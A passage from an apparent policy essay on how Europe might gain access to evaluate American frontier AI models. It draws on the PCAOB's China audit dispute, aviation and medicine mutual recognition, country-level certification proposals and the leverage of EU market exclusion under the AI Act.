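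The PCAOB said its access "was only possible because of the leverage" Congress had created. The board is praising the law that gave it more power, but the timing supports its claim. Rappler (2023) reports that access followed more than a decade of negotiations, and China signed an agreement less than two years after Congress passed the law. China may also have had other reasons to want calmer financial relations.

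The three conditions would make a good minimum standard for AI evaluations. METR's October review of Anthropic, based on a single internal report, fell well short of it. The PCAOB's approach to publication may be just as useful. The PCAOB leaves weaknesses in a firm's quality controls out of its public reports and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix them within a year. An AI evaluator could treat weaknesses in a model's safeguards in much the same way, although a year would be far too long.

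### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying this kind of oversight to whole countries. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or individual models, if their rules and oversight met international standards. Other countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

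The idea draws partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee aviation, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar body that would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance.

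Certification could avoid much of the dispute over access. International auditors would examine how the American authorities test models. Developers would not have to show their weights or training methods to European officials, and the US government would not have to let a foreign regulator test every new model.

The United States would probably fail any serious version of the test today, because its pre-release testing is voluntary and the framework is secret. If the new organisation lowered the standard so that the United States could pass, Europe would learn very little from its certificate. If it kept the standard, European governments would have to decide whether to ban products that depend on the most capable American models. The US government would also have to let foreigners judge its oversight, and it declined to sign even the voluntary Paris Call.

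A country's certificate also would not show that its authorities had examined any particular AI model well. The FAA was among the world's most experienced aviation regulators when it approved the 737 MAX with a flawed flight-control system.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

Aviation and medicines regulators can accept each other's work because they check against similar rules. Under the aviation agreement, the two sides may write an annex on mutual acceptance only where their standards and procedures are "sufficiently compatible". AI testers have no common standard, not even for scoring a model's refusals. Regulators could probably agree on hacking tests first, because CAISI and UK AISI already run some together.

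AI models also change much faster than aircraft. The first 737 MAX took almost five years to go from application to approval. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November 2026, or about one every 11 weeks. At that pace, it would release about eight more during a review as long as EASA's. Regulators would do better to assess a developer's safety procedures regularly and run short tests on each new model, much as medicine inspectors check how a factory works without testing every tablet.

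The military value of frontier models is a harder problem. The aviation agreement covers only civil aircraft, but an agreement on civilian AI could not simply leave out the military version, because the NSA and a bank can use the same model. China eventually opened audit papers that it had considered sensitive, so governments can give way on such matters. But a frontier model, unlike an audit paper, could be used to break into a power station, so the United States has a stronger reason to keep control of its models than China had with those papers.

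Europe also has less to offer in return. Airbus needs American approval as much as Boeing needs European approval, and Europe and the United States each have medicine factories that supply the other. But the developers of the leading closed models are American, so Washington would gain little from a right to inspect European developers. In this respect, Europe's position is most like that of the United States in its audit dispute with China, which had little to gain from granting the access the Americans wanted. The United States got that access by threatening to close its market.

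### Whether Europe could use the same threat

The Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model whose developer breaks the AI Act. Losing the European market would cost most large developers more than a fine. The maximum fine for a large developer is 3 per cent of annual turnover, so a year without European sales would cost it more revenue if Europe accounted for a larger share of turnover than that. For example, a developer with a steady turnover of €20 billion that makes 15 per cent of its sales in the EU would lose €3 billion in sales over a year, five times the maximum fine of €600 million. Its profits would fall by less, especially if it was short of computing power and could sell the freed capacity elsewhere.

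A similar threat from a European authority has worked before. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The company restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and controls. But giving foreign evaluators access to a frontier model is a much bigger demand than these changes, which OpenAI could make easily and without asking the US government.

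European customers would suffer too. If the SEC had banned trading in Chinese companies' shares, American investors would have lost money, but they could have bought other shares. A European hospital or software company that has built its systems around one model cannot switch as easily. Chinese open-weight models are an alternative, but they are some months behind the best American ones.

A ban would be particularly awkward for a model like Mythos because it would take the model away from ENISA and from European companies that use it to find flaws in their software, while attackers outside Europe could still use whatever tools they had. If the developer had never offered the model in Europe, it would lose nothing from a ban. To pressure the developer, the EU would have to threaten its other products, such as a chatbot with millions of European users. The AI Act does not clearly allow this,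 because it applies to each model separately.

The EU could make the threat more credible by passing a law with a fixed timetable, as Congress did. For example, the Commission could issue a public finding whenever a developer or its government prevented an evaluation. A first finding could exclude the developer from new public contracts, and a second, six months later, could stop it from selling new frontier models in the EU. Customers could keep the models they already used. The American law's two-year period would be too long, because the developer might replace the disputed model several times before it faced any penalty.

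Such a law would work best against a developer that chose to refuse access while its rivals cooperated. European customers could switch to a rival's comparable model, and the developer could end the dispute at any time by giving regulators access to its own. The EU could probably cope with excluding one company for a few months.

The threat is much less credible if the US government forbids all American developers to cooperate. The EU would then have to exclude most of the leading models at once, and the developers could not comply with its demands. They could only lobby Washington to let them cooperate. This might work, because the Trump administration wants other countries to buy American AI. Chinese companies' need for American investors probably influenced Beijing in a similar way. But Washington could also respond with tariffs or further limits on European access to models, and European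 governments would have to maintain the ban despite complaints from their own companies.
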